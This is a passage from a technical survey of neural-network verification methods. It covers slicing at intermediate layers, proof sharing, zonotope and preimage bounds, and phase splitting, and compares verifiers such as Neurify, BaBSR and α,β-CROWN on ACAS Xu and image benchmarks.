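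The same calculation for the fully connected MNIST networks gives these upper limits on the saving:

| Hidden layers | Total multiplications | After the first hidden layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 24 | 19,632 | 816 | 4% |
| Two of 50 | 42,200 | 3,000 | 7% |
| Ten of 10 | 8,840 | 1,000 | 11% |
| Ten of 20 | 19,480 | 3,800 | 20% |
| Twenty of 20 | 23,480 | 7,800 | 33% |
| Two of 512 | 668,672 | 267,264 | 40% |

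The network with the largest possible saving, 40%, would also need 10¹⁵⁴ slices. The conflict between the saving and the number of slices is even sharper on ACAS Xu, where 98% of the multiplications come after the first hidden layer, but slicing that layer takes 10¹⁵ slices.

Narrow, deep networks benefit most. In the network with twenty layers of 20 units, slicing could save up to a third of the multiplications with about a million slices. With layers of this width and 784 input pixels, a network would need 40 hidden layers before the suffix accounted for more than half of the multiplications.

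Storage is another obstacle. Even if every suffix of the network with ten layers of 20 reduced to a linear function, each would need 210 numbers (200 weights and 10 constants). About 1.05 million slices would then take 220 million numbers, about 11,000 times as many as the original network. For the network with ten layers of 10, the ratio is about 13, which is much more practical. The slides by Lahav and Katz list a compressed representation of the sliced network as future work.

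Slicing at a later layer lengthens the prefix and leaves even less computation to save. Convolutions account for about 74% of the multiplications in the convolutional MNIST network and 95% in DAVE. Both networks have a last hidden layer of 100 neurons, but only 1,000 multiplications come after it, less than 0.2% of the total.

One of Wang and colleagues' networks for detecting malicious Android apps is an even clearer case. It takes 545,334 inputs and has hidden layers of 200 and 10 neurons. Splitting each of the 10 neurons' ranges in half gives only 1,024 slices, but the suffix has 20 multiplications, compared with about 109 million in the prefix.

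Lahav and Katz also planned to split a network into several parts, remove unnecessary neurons from each, and rejoin the parts. This could shorten the prefix, but only by removing neurons that are unnecessary for every input, because the program runs the prefix before it selects a slice.

The limit on savings applies to evaluation and is a poor guide to how hard a proof would be. Verification is hard mainly because of the ReLUs, not the weighted sums. In the network with ten layers of 20, the first layer's weighted sums take 80% of the multiplications, but all 200 ReLUs come after them. A verifier that slices these sums would therefore leave almost all of the difficulty in the suffix, which depends on 20 numbers instead of 784.

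## What intermediate slices can and cannot prove

To prove a property from the suffix, a verifier needs the reachable set of the sliced layer, which is the set of values the prefix can produce there from allowed inputs. If the property holds for every value in this set, it holds for every allowed input. Verifiers can rarely compute the set exactly, so they put a box around it, with a range for each neuron. A proof over the box is sound because the box contains the whole reachable set. But the box usually contains combinations of values that no allowed input produces, and the suffix may violate the property on one of these even if the network satisfies it for every allowed input.

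### Why the suffix alone can fail

In the running example, with a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), the task is to prove that y = −a − b stays above −1.25d. Suppose we slice at the layer that holds a and b. Each lies in [0, d], so the box is a square with sides of length d. At least one of the two is always zero, so the reachable set is only two edges of this square.

The suffix's true output at the corner (d, d) is −2d. However finely we cut the square, some slice contains that corner, and no sound lower bound for that slice can be higher than −2d. Slicing therefore never proves the property from the suffix alone. As the grid gets finer, the region covered by failing slices shrinks towards the triangle where a + b is at least 1.25d, but it always includes that triangle, which covers 28% of the square.

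The choice of layer matters here. Two slices of s were enough to prove the same property from the suffix, because s can take every value between −d and d. Slicing one step later, at a and b, fails at every resolution.

When a layer is wider than the input, almost all of the box is unreachable. For example, an ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so the reachable set of a 50-neuron layer has at most five dimensions, while the box that contains it has 50.

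A narrow layer after an image does better, but some corners of the box around its values are still unreachable. Suppose two neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Each neuron has the range [−2, 2], but the pairs of values form a diamond that covers only half of the square. The corner (2, 2), for example, is unreachable because it would require x1 to be 2. The reachable share falls quickly as neurons are added. If ten neurons take weighted sums of 784 pixels, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution, the reachable sums fill only about 0.2% of the box around them. Trained weights are not independent, and neurons with similar weights reduce the share further.

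A coarse grid doesn't separate these corners from the reachable values. Halving the ranges of ten neurons gives 1,024 slices, which all meet at the centre of the box. The centre of the perturbation ball produces that point, and nearby images produce points around it in every direction (unless one neuron's weights are a combination of the others'), so every slice contains reachable values. Each slice also contains one corner of the box, and a suffix-only proof has to cover that corner too.

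### Proofs that keep the prefix

The remedy is to use the prefix to show that the failing slices are unreachable. For the running example, cutting the ranges of a and b into five equal pieces gives 25 slices. The table shows the lower bound on y in each slice that passes:

| | b: 0 to 0.2d | 0.2d to 0.4d | 0.4d to 0.6d | 0.6d to 0.8d | 0.8d to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 0 to 0.2d | −0.4d | −0.6d | −0.8d | −d | −1.2d |
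| 0.2d to 0.4d | −0.6d | −0.8d | −d | −1.2d | unreachable |
| 0.4d to 0.6d | −0.8d | −d | −1.2d | unreachable | unreachable |
| 0.6d to 0.8d | −d | −1.2d | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |
| 0.8d to d | −1.2d | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable | unreachable |

Fifteen slices pass because their bounds are above −1.25d. In the other ten, both a and b are at least 0.2d. This requires s to be at least 0.2d for a and at most −0.2d for b, which can't both hold, so no input reaches these slices. Six of the slices that pass are also unreachable, but the proof doesn't rely on this. The same 25 slices work for any number of inputs. A 4 × 4 grid narrowly fails, because the slice with a up to 0.25d and b from 0.75d to d is reachable and its bound is exactly −1.25d.

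A verifier can also use the prefix to tighten the reachable slices. If b is at least 0.5d, then s is negative and a must be zero, so the bound is −d. With this step, a 2 × 2 grid is enough.

If the verifier slices the first hidden layer, it can check whether a slice is reachable with one linear program. If a neuron's output range starts above zero, its weighted sum must lie in the same range. If the range starts at zero, the weighted sum only has an upper limit. Both are linear constraints on the pixels, so more pixels make each linear program larger but don't increase the number of slices. If the verifier slices the weighted sums and includes the first layer's equations whenever it bounds the output, the calculation excludes unreachable values, and finer slices bring the bound towards the true minimum.

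Slicing a later layer is harder. The prefix then contains ReLUs, so deciding exactly whether a slice is reachable is another verification query. Making the slices smaller may not help, since very different images can produce nearly the same values at the sliced layer, and the neurons before it may remain unstable however small the slice is.

One reachability check can rule out many slices. In the example, the conflict between a ≥ 0.2d and b ≥ 0.2d eliminates 16 of the 25. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such conflicts to rule out combinations of phases instead of boxes. Its verifier is designed for Ising machines, special hardware that searches over binary variables. The search picks a phase for every neuron, and a linear program checks whether any input produces that combination. If none does,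 the verifier finds the first layer where the phases become impossible and removes neurons from the conflict until only the necessary ones are left. It then excludes every combination that has the same conflict and the same phases in the earlier layers.

Helly's theorem, a result about when convex sets have a point in common, implies that the conflict never needs to involve more than n + 1 neurons, where n is the number of network inputs. For a network with 4 inputs and 24 ReLUs, the limit is five. This cut the average time to check a sample at six perturbation sizes to 3.0 seconds, from 40.8 with a standard way of excluding impossible combinations. For an MNIST image, the limit is 785 neurons, which is more than most layers contain. The limit can be much lower if the neurons depend on only a few independent sums. In the running example, both neurons depend on s alone, so two are always enough.

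### Cutting the network in two

Several verification methods cut a network at a hidden layer without slicing that layer. Their results are evidence of how much a proof loses at the cut, but they do not directly test slicing there.

Li and colleagues suggest such a cut for networks that are too large for their hardware. An ordinary computer calculates a box around the values at the chosen layer, using interval arithmetic or tighter linear bounds. The Ising machine then searches for the worst output of the suffix over that box. Their MNIST network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, so a cut after the first would leave 32 ReLUs for the machine instead of 96. Li and colleagues note that the method is sound but no longer complete, and report no experiment with it. Slicing the box would not restore completeness, for the same reason that slicing never settles the corner (d, d).

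#### Assuming a box instead of proving it

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) sliced a network close to its output. The network, developed by Audi, computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. One property they wanted to prove was that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. "The road bends right" is practically impossible to define as constraints on pixels, so they trained a second, smaller network to recognise it from the values of neurons near the output. A verifier then searches for values of these neurons at which the small network detects a right bend and the main network steers far left. If there are none, the property holds for every image that the small network classifies as a right bend.

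The verifier still needs a set of hidden values to search. Bounds computed from all possible images would be sound, but they would also cover images that have no texture or that no camera would take, and experts reject counterexamples based on such images. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the network on the training images and recorded each neuron's smallest and largest values. If a neuron's values on those images run from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes they always stay within that range. While the car is driving, a monitor checks this assumption and raises a warning if a value falls outside it.

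The result is a conditional proof. It covers any image whose hidden values stay within the recorded set, including images that aren't in the training data, but it doesn't show that the hidden values of all real images stay within that set. The proof also depends on the small network. If there is a probability γ that an image shows a right bend and the small network misses it, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

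Plain boxes were often too loose even near the output, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of neighbouring neurons, which removes some corners. Whether this helps depends on which combinations of values are unreachable. It would not help in the running example, because the difference a − b is zero both at the unreachable corner (d, d) and when s = 0. A limit on the sum a + b would remove the corner.

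With training images from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, Cheng and colleagues could prove the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on when the road bends right, and they suspected a flaw in the network itself. Properties about traffic in adjacent lanes were also out of reach. The small network detected that traffic little better than chance, probably because the main network had already discarded the information by the layers near its output. Cutting near the output keeps the suffix small, but it restricts properties to information still present at that layer.

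#### Keeping a few layers before the cut

A verifier can also keep part of the prefix. *Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) computes the range of each neuron from a window of layers. To bound a neuron in layer l, it includes only the constraints of layers l − s to l, and it moves this window forward through the network. A wider window preserves more of the links between neurons but makes each optimisation problem larger.

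In the running example, the window has to reach back to s. The triangle relaxation then links a and b to the same quantity, and the bound is −d. If the window covers only the last step, from a and b to y, the bound is −2d.

Huang and colleagues also tighten the relaxation of individual neurons, layer by layer. They enclose the graph of the activation function in a polygon, which fits more closely as the number of segments increases. Extra segments require integer variables, which make the problem harder to solve, and the window limits their number. In tests on deep networks, their output ranges were significantly more precise than those of earlier methods. Adding segments resembles cutting a hidden neuron's range into pieces, but the solver handles all the pieces in one problem instead of dividing the layer into separate slices.

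### Reusing proofs at a hidden layer

Proof sharing is closer to the proposal, because it stores hidden-layer boxes on which a verifier has already checked the suffix. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) calls these boxes templates. For each new query, the verifier computes bounds up to the template's layer. If the resulting box lies inside a template, the property holds and the verifier skips the suffix. Otherwise, it continues as usual.

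Proof sharing avoids both of the main obstacles to slicing at an intermediate layer. The templates don't have to cover the whole layer, so their number need not grow exponentially with the number of neurons. If a template fails because of an unreachable corner, the verifier loses some time but can still try to prove the query in the ordinary way.

Fischer and colleagues measured how often the boxes of different queries overlap in this way. They used an MNIST classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. The template was the box produced by a perturbation ball, in which every pixel changes slightly. The new queries were 2 × 2 patches, in which four pixels can take any value, so the set of allowed images was not inside the ball. They tested two random patch positions on each of 1,000 images:

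| Radius of the ball | Patches inside the template at layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.2 | 62.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% |

Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons why later layers have more matches. The first, which is encouraging for the proposal, is that the network turns pixels into more general features, so similar images produce increasingly similar values. The second is that bounds get looser from layer to layer, so the template's box grows and contains more. But a larger box also makes the suffix harder to verify.

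Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, explain when sharing a template across queries fails. A neuron that is unstable in a query must also be unstable in any template that contains the query, so a template that covers many queries inherits the unstable neurons of all of them. If these neurons differ from query to query, the template's bounds become too loose for a proof. The same trade-off would apply to slices, since wide slices keep the number of slices low but leave more unstable neurons in each suffix.

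To measure this, Das and colleagues count the neurons that are stable in at least a given share of the queries. They tested networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, trained with six methods on two image datasets. At the first layer, the count usually fell quickly as they raised the required share, and very few queries matched a template. In later layers, more neurons were stable across queries and more queries matched. A high count alone does not ensure matches. On CIFAR-10, the early layers of two networks had many neurons that were stable in most queries but few matches, because the neurons' ranges still differed too much between queries.

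Matching a template at a late layer saves little time. If all L layers take equally long and a share ρ of the queries match at layer k, the fraction of time saved is at most ρ(L − k)/L. With seven layers and a match for every query, a template at layer 2 could make verification up to 3.5 times faster, but a template at layer 6 could make it at most 1.17 times faster.

Das and colleagues built a tool, FastCert, that tries out templates on 200 sample queries and uses them only at layers where they are likely to save time. They compared it with the earlier practice of always using one template at layers 2 and 3. Each network had 750,000 queries, generated from ten images, in which chosen sets of pixels can take any value. These are some of the results, with speed relative to a verifier without templates:

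| Images and training | Matches, fixed layers | Matches, FastCert | Speed, fixed layers | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness to patches | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91× | 2.10× |
| MNIST, standard training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21× | 1.34× |
| MNIST, trained on attacked images | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91× | 1.17× |
| CIFAR-10, trained for provable robustness to patches | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31× | 1.45× |
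| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92× | 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90× | 0.99× |

Across all the tests, FastCert was on average 1.13 times faster than the fixed rule. The differences between networks matter more for slicing. In some image networks, a few boxes at a hidden layer cover almost all the queries about an image, while in others no useful box covers any. Coverage is better in networks trained for provable robustness, and worse for colour photographs than for digits.

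These experiments test one part of the proposal, namely whether one proof about the suffix can serve many inputs. They do not divide the layer's values into slices, and each template serves queries about a single image.

#### Hidden patterns as stepping stones

The ACAS Xu proof by Gopinath and colleagues uses a slice of a hidden layer, defined by a pattern of phases. It first shows that every input in the region produces this pattern, which is information about the prefix that a suffix-only proof lacks.

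Gopinath and colleagues also explain why slicing a hidden layer can be more useful than slicing the inputs. A pattern at one layer describes a convex region of that layer's values, but it corresponds to a union of convex regions in the input space, one for each compatible combination of phases in the earlier layers. A single hidden slice can therefore contain inputs that lie far apart but that the network treats alike, whereas an input slice contains only neighbours. However, the layer must not be too close to the output, where a pattern may do little more than restate the property, and proving that the inputs produce the pattern becomes as hard as the original problem.

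Six years later, *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presented a tool based on this approach. Its rules can refer to the values of hidden neurons as well as their phases, so they are closer to slices with ranges. One application is compositional verification, which combines proofs about parts of a network into a proof about the whole. The ACAS Xu result is still limited evidence for images, because the network has only five inputs and the slices restrict phases instead of cutting ranges into pieces.

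### Carrying constraints back towards the input

A verifier can start from the outputs it must rule out, instead of slicing the hidden layer and then discarding unreachable slices. In the running example, a counterexample requires a + b to be at least 1.25d. Since neither a nor b can exceed d, each must be at least 0.25d. But then s would have to be both positive and negative, so there is no counterexample, and the verifier has checked one region instead of 25 slices.

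The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of values that lead to those outputs. Computing it exactly is impractical for large networks, so PREMAP, the method that Zhang and colleagues tested on patches, approximates it with linear bounds on the output. Inputs are certainly in the preimage if the lower bound meets the output condition, and certainly outside it if the upper bound fails the condition. PREMAP shrinks the undecided region between the two by splitting on inputs or hidden neurons.

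To prove that a bad output never occurs, a verifier must show that an approximation containing the output's whole preimage is empty. With an approximation that lies inside the preimage of the good outputs, it can prove that at least a certain share of the inputs produce good outputs. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns positions on a square to four parking lots. By measuring the area of such an approximation, a verifier can prove that the network answers "lot 1" for at least 90% of the positions in lot 1.

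PREMAP works back to the inputs of the whole network and does not slice a hidden layer, but the same technique could support intermediate-layer slicing. Applying it to the suffix would show which part of the hidden layer needs checking, and a verifier would only have to slice that part. Applying it to the prefix would show which inputs, if any, can reach a given slice. For an MNIST network with a first layer of ten neurons, the suffix calculation would take place in 10 dimensions instead of 784.

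#### Links that a box discards

The corner (d, d) is a problem because a box treats a and b as independent. A zonotope keeps them linked. It describes a set as a centre plus a combination of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. For the running example, it gives

a = d/4 + s/2 + e1·d/4

b = d/4 − s/2 + e2·d/4

where e1 and e2 are factors that cover the approximation error at the two ReLUs. When we add a and b, s cancels, and the largest possible sum is d. The zonotope therefore excludes the corner and proves the property without any slices. A method that cuts the network in two could pass this shape to the suffix instead of a box.

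*Out of the Shadows* uses these shared factors to turn constraints on the output into constraints on the inputs, which is possible because the factors that describe the inputs also appear in the formulas for every later layer. In a two-input example from the paper, an output is unsafe if its first value is at least 1.5. The zonotope gives this value as 1 + β1/2 − β2/2, where β1 and β2 are the factors of the two inputs. Any counterexample must therefore have β1 − β2 ≥ 1, which holds in an eighth of the input square. The verifier discards the rest, computes new bounds for the smaller set and repeats.

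Koller, Ladner and Althoff, who developed the method, measured its effect on two ACAS Xu properties. The table shows the average number of subproblems:

| Method | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints carried back | 1,073 | 24,786 |
| Directly from output to input | 407 | 1,983 |
| One layer at a time | 406 | 1,024 |

Going back one layer at a time works better on property 3 because each step only has to allow for the approximation errors in later layers. The verifier uses hidden layers to identify which inputs matter, but it does not divide the hidden layers' values into boxes. The comparison covers only networks with five inputs, where it is easy to make the input set much smaller. On an image, a linear condition may exclude many combinations of pixel values but hardly narrow the range of any single pixel.

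#### Working through the layers in order

*Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen et al., 2022) combines constraints on the inputs with splits at hidden neurons. Its verifier, LayerSAR, finds the first layer that still has unstable neurons and splits on the phase of the unstable neuron with the widest range. All neurons in earlier layers have fixed phases, so this neuron's weighted sum is an exact linear function of the inputs. Each split therefore fixes at least one neuron in both halves, which halving an input's range does not guarantee, so the search never goes deeper than the initial number of unstable neurons.

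In one LayerSAR example, two inputs x and y lie in [0, 1] and the output must not exceed 0. The first bounds place the output in [−4, 1]. The upper bound is −3x + 2y − 1, so a counterexample requires 2y > 3x + 1. LayerSAR then splits on a neuron that computes 3x − 2y. The active half contradicts this condition, so it needs no further work. In the inactive half, the condition narrows the ranges to x ≤ 0.34 and y ≥ 0.5, and the next round of bounds completes the proof.

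LayerSAR settled all 180 ACAS Xu test queries in a total of 188 seconds. Two other verifiers, nnenum and Venus2, also settled all of them, but took 400 and 527 seconds. Neurify took 21,443 seconds and left five unsettled.

The method was less successful on MNIST. Yin and colleagues tested 25 images on networks with two hidden layers of 24, 50 or 512 neurons. The three fastest verifiers all proved most of the robust cases when the allowed change per pixel was small. For medium changes, LayerSAR proved fewer cases than nnenum and Venus2 because its bounds were looser, but for large changes it was better at finding counterexamples. Narrowing the input ranges also takes more work on images because it requires two linear programs for each pixel, so LayerSAR can be set to do it only after every few splits.

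LayerSAR splits a hidden neuron's range only at zero and keeps the whole network in every subproblem, so its results are evidence about phase splitting, not about slicing a layer into boxes.

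## Splitting on the phases of hidden neurons

LayerSAR is one of many verifiers that split on phases. Developers of image verifiers turned to this method because input slicing did not scale to hundreds of pixels. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and creates a case for each phase, one where the neuron's weighted sum is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The neuron is linear in both cases, so the verifier doesn't need the triangle relaxation for it.

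Like the intermediate-layer slicing proposed by Lahav and Katz, phase splitting cuts the range of a hidden neuron instead of a pixel. But it cuts one neuron at a time, always at zero, and keeps the whole network in both resulting cases. Intermediate-layer slicing would cut many neurons of one layer at once, at any values, and a proof that used only the suffix would not need the prefix.

Splitting on the phase of a neuron in the first hidden layer cuts the box of allowed images along that neuron's boundary, which usually runs at an angle to the box's sides. No finite number of box-shaped slices can follow a slanted boundary exactly.

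The running example needs only two cases, whatever the number of inputs, whereas halving input ranges took 2⁵⁸⁹ slices for 784 inputs. If s ≤ 0, then a is zero and b is at most d, so y ≥ −d. If s ≥ 0, then b is zero and a is at most d, which gives the same bound.

This works because both neurons receive the same quantity s. Suppose instead that one neuron sums the pixels and the other separately sums their negatives. When the first sum is positive, interval arithmetic still lets b reach d, because it calculates b's range from the pixels, whose ranges have not changed. The bound therefore stays at −2d. A linear program gives a tighter bound because it can include the inequality x1 + … + xd ≥ 0 when it bounds b. A phase split thus needs a bounding method that can use an oblique constraint.

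According to Bunel and colleagues, an advantage of input slicing is that narrower input ranges make it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, while splitting on a neuron's phase may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. Phase splitting may also create combinations of phases that no input can produce, whereas a slice of the inputs is never empty.

### The worst case

With n unstable neurons, phase splitting produces up to 2ⁿ cases. Once a case fixes every phase, the network is linear within that case and one linear program decides whether the property holds, so the search always ends. Input slicing is not guaranteed to end, and may never prove a property that holds with no margin.

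With a small change to the running example, phase splitting needs as many cases as input slicing. Suppose each input xi has its own pair of neurons, ReLU(xi) and ReLU(−xi), and y is minus the sum of all 2d outputs. The true minimum is again −d, and interval arithmetic again gives −2d. A split at xi = 0 settles one pair and raises the bound by 1, so every branch of a proof that y > −1.25d needs more than 0.75d splits. For 784 inputs that makes 2⁵⁸⁹ cases, the same number as for input slicing, because both methods now make the same cuts. Phase splitting therefore needs few cases when a few neurons cause most of the looseness, but having many inputs does not guarantee this.

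The limit of 2ⁿ is often far too pessimistic, since many combinations of phases cannot occur. For example, nine neurons might compute t − 1, t − 2 and so on up to t − 9 from one quantity t between 0 and 10. The limit is then 512 combinations, but the neurons become active one after another as t grows, so only ten are possible.

Even networks built to be hard can be manageable at moderate size. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas. Under Ladner and colleagues' construction, the largest can have 100 inputs and 700 ReLUs. Four verifiers settled all 100 queries.

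### Choosing a neuron and a case

Neurify, ReluVal's successor, splits the unstable neuron whose input has the largest gradient. Wu and colleagues instead look for a balanced split. They define the polarity of a neuron with bounds l and u as

p = (l + u)/(u − l)

A neuron with the range [−2, 2] has polarity 0, and one with the range [−1, 3] has polarity 0.5. If the polarity is close to 1 or −1, one case will probably be easy and the other nearly as hard as the original problem. The rule therefore picks the neuron with polarity closest to 0. It considers only the first 5% of the unstable neurons, counting from the input, because early neurons affect more of the network. Balanced cases also finish sooner when run in parallel. On two cores, cases that take 150 and 160 seconds finish before cases that take 10 and 300 seconds, although the total work is the same.

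Bunel and colleagues score each split by estimating how much it would raise the final bound. The main part of the score is the largest gap between the triangle and the ReLU, multiplied by the weight of that neuron's error in the output bound. A neuron with a large triangle therefore scores low if its error has little effect on the output bound. Another term accounts for the bias. One backward pass through the network scores every unstable neuron, while their rule for splitting inputs takes 1,568 calculations on an MNIST image.

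The score assumes that a split leaves the other neurons unchanged. This is wrong when neurons in the same layer receive similar sums, because fixing one then restricts the others. In Bunel and colleagues' results, the score also seemed to become less reliable deep in the search. They cite Lu and Kumar (2020), who trained a graph neural network to imitate a slower, more accurate rule, though this takes a lot of computation in advance. The developers of the verifier NeuralSAT have since applied reinforcement learning to verification, in a paper accepted in 2026.

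A verifier can also avoid some splits. Before the main search, Wu and colleagues assume for each unstable neuron that it is in the phase with the smaller range, and give the solver two seconds to refute this. If the solver succeeds, the neuron can only be in the other phase and never needs a split.

The order in which a verifier searches the two cases matters mostly when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to cover both. Wu and colleagues search the phase with the wider range first. On their MNIST queries, this raised the number of counterexamples found from 22 to 26 and the number of proofs from 181 to 183. The proofs perhaps increased because the same rule guides how their solver repairs inconsistent values. Newer methods rank all open cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, builds on two such methods from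 2025.

### Both methods on the same queries

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of split inside Marabou, with an hour for each query. The table shows how many properties each version proved:

| Networks | Inputs | Queries | One core, no division | Input slicing, eight cores | Phase splitting, eight cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 141 | 110 | 147 |
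| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 140 | 78 | 181 |

TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position from a camera image. Some of the queries in the total have counterexamples. Marabou splits on phases internally when it gets stuck, so the single-core version also uses splitting. The experiment compares ways of dividing a query before Marabou runs on the parts.

On ACAS Xu, input slicing was slightly better than phase splitting. On both sets of image networks, input slicing did worse than no division, even with eight times the cores and memory. Wu and colleagues observed that after a poor split, one or even both parts can take as long as the original query.

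The time limits make input slicing very slow when the slices are no easier to verify. The program starts with one part per core and a time limit of one second for every ten neurons, so 20 seconds for a network of 200. If a part runs out of time, the program divides it into four and allows each new part 1.5 times as long. If every slice still needs ten minutes, the limit passes ten minutes only after nine rounds, when there are about two million slices. Phase splitting follows the same schedule, but its parts get easier to verify.

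Input slicing did help find counterexamples on MNIST. It found 19, compared with 11 for the single core and 22 for phase splitting. Finding a counterexample in any one slice is enough to disprove the property, whereas a proof has to cover every slice.

#### Neurify and ReluVal

Wang and colleagues made two changes when they replaced ReluVal with Neurify. Neurify computes tighter bounds because it keeps linear formulas for unstable neurons instead of replacing the formulas with constants. It also splits on neuron phases and passes each case to a linear solver. To separate the two effects, the team built a version of ReluVal with the new bounds and tested all three verifiers on 100 MNIST images, with a limit of 600 seconds. Each pixel could change by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

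The better bounds allowed ReluVal to settle 15% more cases on average. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify's refinement then settled up to 65% more. (They call the baseline only "ReluVal", but the experiment used the improved version.) Some of this second gain may come from the linear solver, which only Neurify had, rather than from where Neurify splits. The solver applies the oblique constraint in each case and also produces possible counterexamples, and finding a real counterexample settles a case too.

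On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, adding refinement to the same bounds reduced the number of timeouts among 100 images from 58 to 12 when each pixel could change by up to 5. With changes of up to 10, timeouts fell only from 100 to 90, but with changes of up to 25 they fell from 100 to 45. The large gain at 25 probably came from counterexamples, which are more common when pixels can change that much.

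When the number of pixels stayed the same, Neurify left more queries open on networks with more neurons. It settled all 500 queries on an MNIST network with 48 ReLUs within an hour each, but left 35 of 500 open on one with 100 ReLUs and 137 of 500 on one with 1,024.

Wang and colleagues also state that ReluVal always times out on MNIST once pixels can change by 5 or more. Yet the ReluVal paper reports proofs for 39.4% of 5,000 images with changes of up to 5. The most likely explanation is that ReluVal verified those images from its first bounds or after very few cuts, and ran out of time on images that needed many. If so, the 39.4% shows how good the bounds were and is not evidence that slicing 784 pixels works. The samples, time limits and trained weights may also have differed.

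#### Phase splitting can fail too

Bunel and colleagues tested verifiers on two convolutional MNIST networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs, both trained to be robust. Their reference method, MIPplanet, represents each ReLU's phase as a binary variable and leaves the search to a commercial solver. They first selected easy queries, those that MIPplanet settled within 100 seconds, and gave the other verifiers the same time limit.

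Four verifiers that split on phases (Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB) settled none of these queries. BaBSB, which slices the inputs, settled some, though far fewer than MIPplanet. BaBSR, which splits on phases using the score described above, was the only branch-and-bound method that performed comparably to MIPplanet.

BaBSR makes the same kind of split as Planet, so that cannot explain the difference. Bunel and colleagues attribute it to BaBSR's choice of neurons and its early detection of counterexamples. The time per case also matters. reluBaB solves a linear program for every neuron, which gives the tightest bounds of the group but is too slow to make progress on a network of this size. BaBSR uses looser bounds on the hidden neurons and examines many more cases.

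On the full set of queries, with a time limit of one hour each, BaBSR did best overall. On the smaller network, its lead over MIPplanet shrank as the queries got harder, and MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest. On the larger network, BaBSR stayed ahead at every level of difficulty. Each linear program takes longer there, so BaBSR makes fewer splits before time runs out, perhaps too few for its score to become unreliable.

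Another experiment varied the number of inputs from 5 to 784, while the network kept four layers of 25 neurons. Queries with more inputs took longer for almost all methods, including those that split on phases, so moving the split into the network did not remove the effect of the number of inputs. One possible reason is that neurons that add up a larger number of varying inputs have wider ranges, so more of them are unstable. The trend is weak evidence, because the whole collection has only 27 networks, one for each number of inputs.

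Input slicing isn't always the better choice, even when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues built networks with 5 to 25 inputs in which neurons of the same layer receive strongly correlated sums. The two verifiers that slice inputs did worst on these networks, and MIPplanet did best. The running example is an extreme case of this correlation, since a receives s and b receives −s.

In their tests on ACAS Xu, cutting the longest input range and splitting on the first unstable neuron gave similar results when both methods used the same tight bounds, but a better choice of which input to cut reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold. BaBSB settled 98.4% of the queries within an hour, compared with 79.3% for Reluplex in two hours.

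### Image verifiers in 2026

Calling a linear solver for every case is slow. On Bunel and colleagues' larger network, each call took more than two seconds. α,β-CROWN instead builds the phase constraints into its linear bounds and calculates these bounds for many cases at once on a GPU.

Suppose a case requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0, both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the output is at least 2x1 + x2. Without the requirement, the lower bound is −3. Since x1 + x2 is never negative in this case, subtracting β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the formula's value, so the minimum of the new formula is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the formula becomes x1 and the bound rises to −1, the exact minimum of 2x1 + x2 under the requirement. The verifier has one β for each split and adjusts them to get the best bound.

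α,β-CROWN also reuses what it learns from cases it has already settled, through a method from 2024 called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has neurons 1, 2 and 3 all active. If p1, p2 and p3 are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, then p1 + p2 + p3 ≤ 2 for every counterexample. Adding this inequality tightens the bounds in other cases. If neuron 3 was not needed for the proof, the stronger inequality p1 + p2 ≤ 1 rules out twice as many combinations. NeuralSAT learns from refuted cases too, using techniques from solvers for logic problems. The clipping method by Zhou and colleagues can also work with phase splits, because the condition on a neuron's sum gives it another inequality to clip with.

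The 2026 results give a rough idea of how much all this adds. The table compares SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, which never splits, with α,β-CROWN, using the results that Ladner and colleagues report:

| Query set | Inputs | Queries | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN | Left open by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 54 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
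| Small image classifiers (the CORA set) | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 21 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 200 | 0 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 8 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

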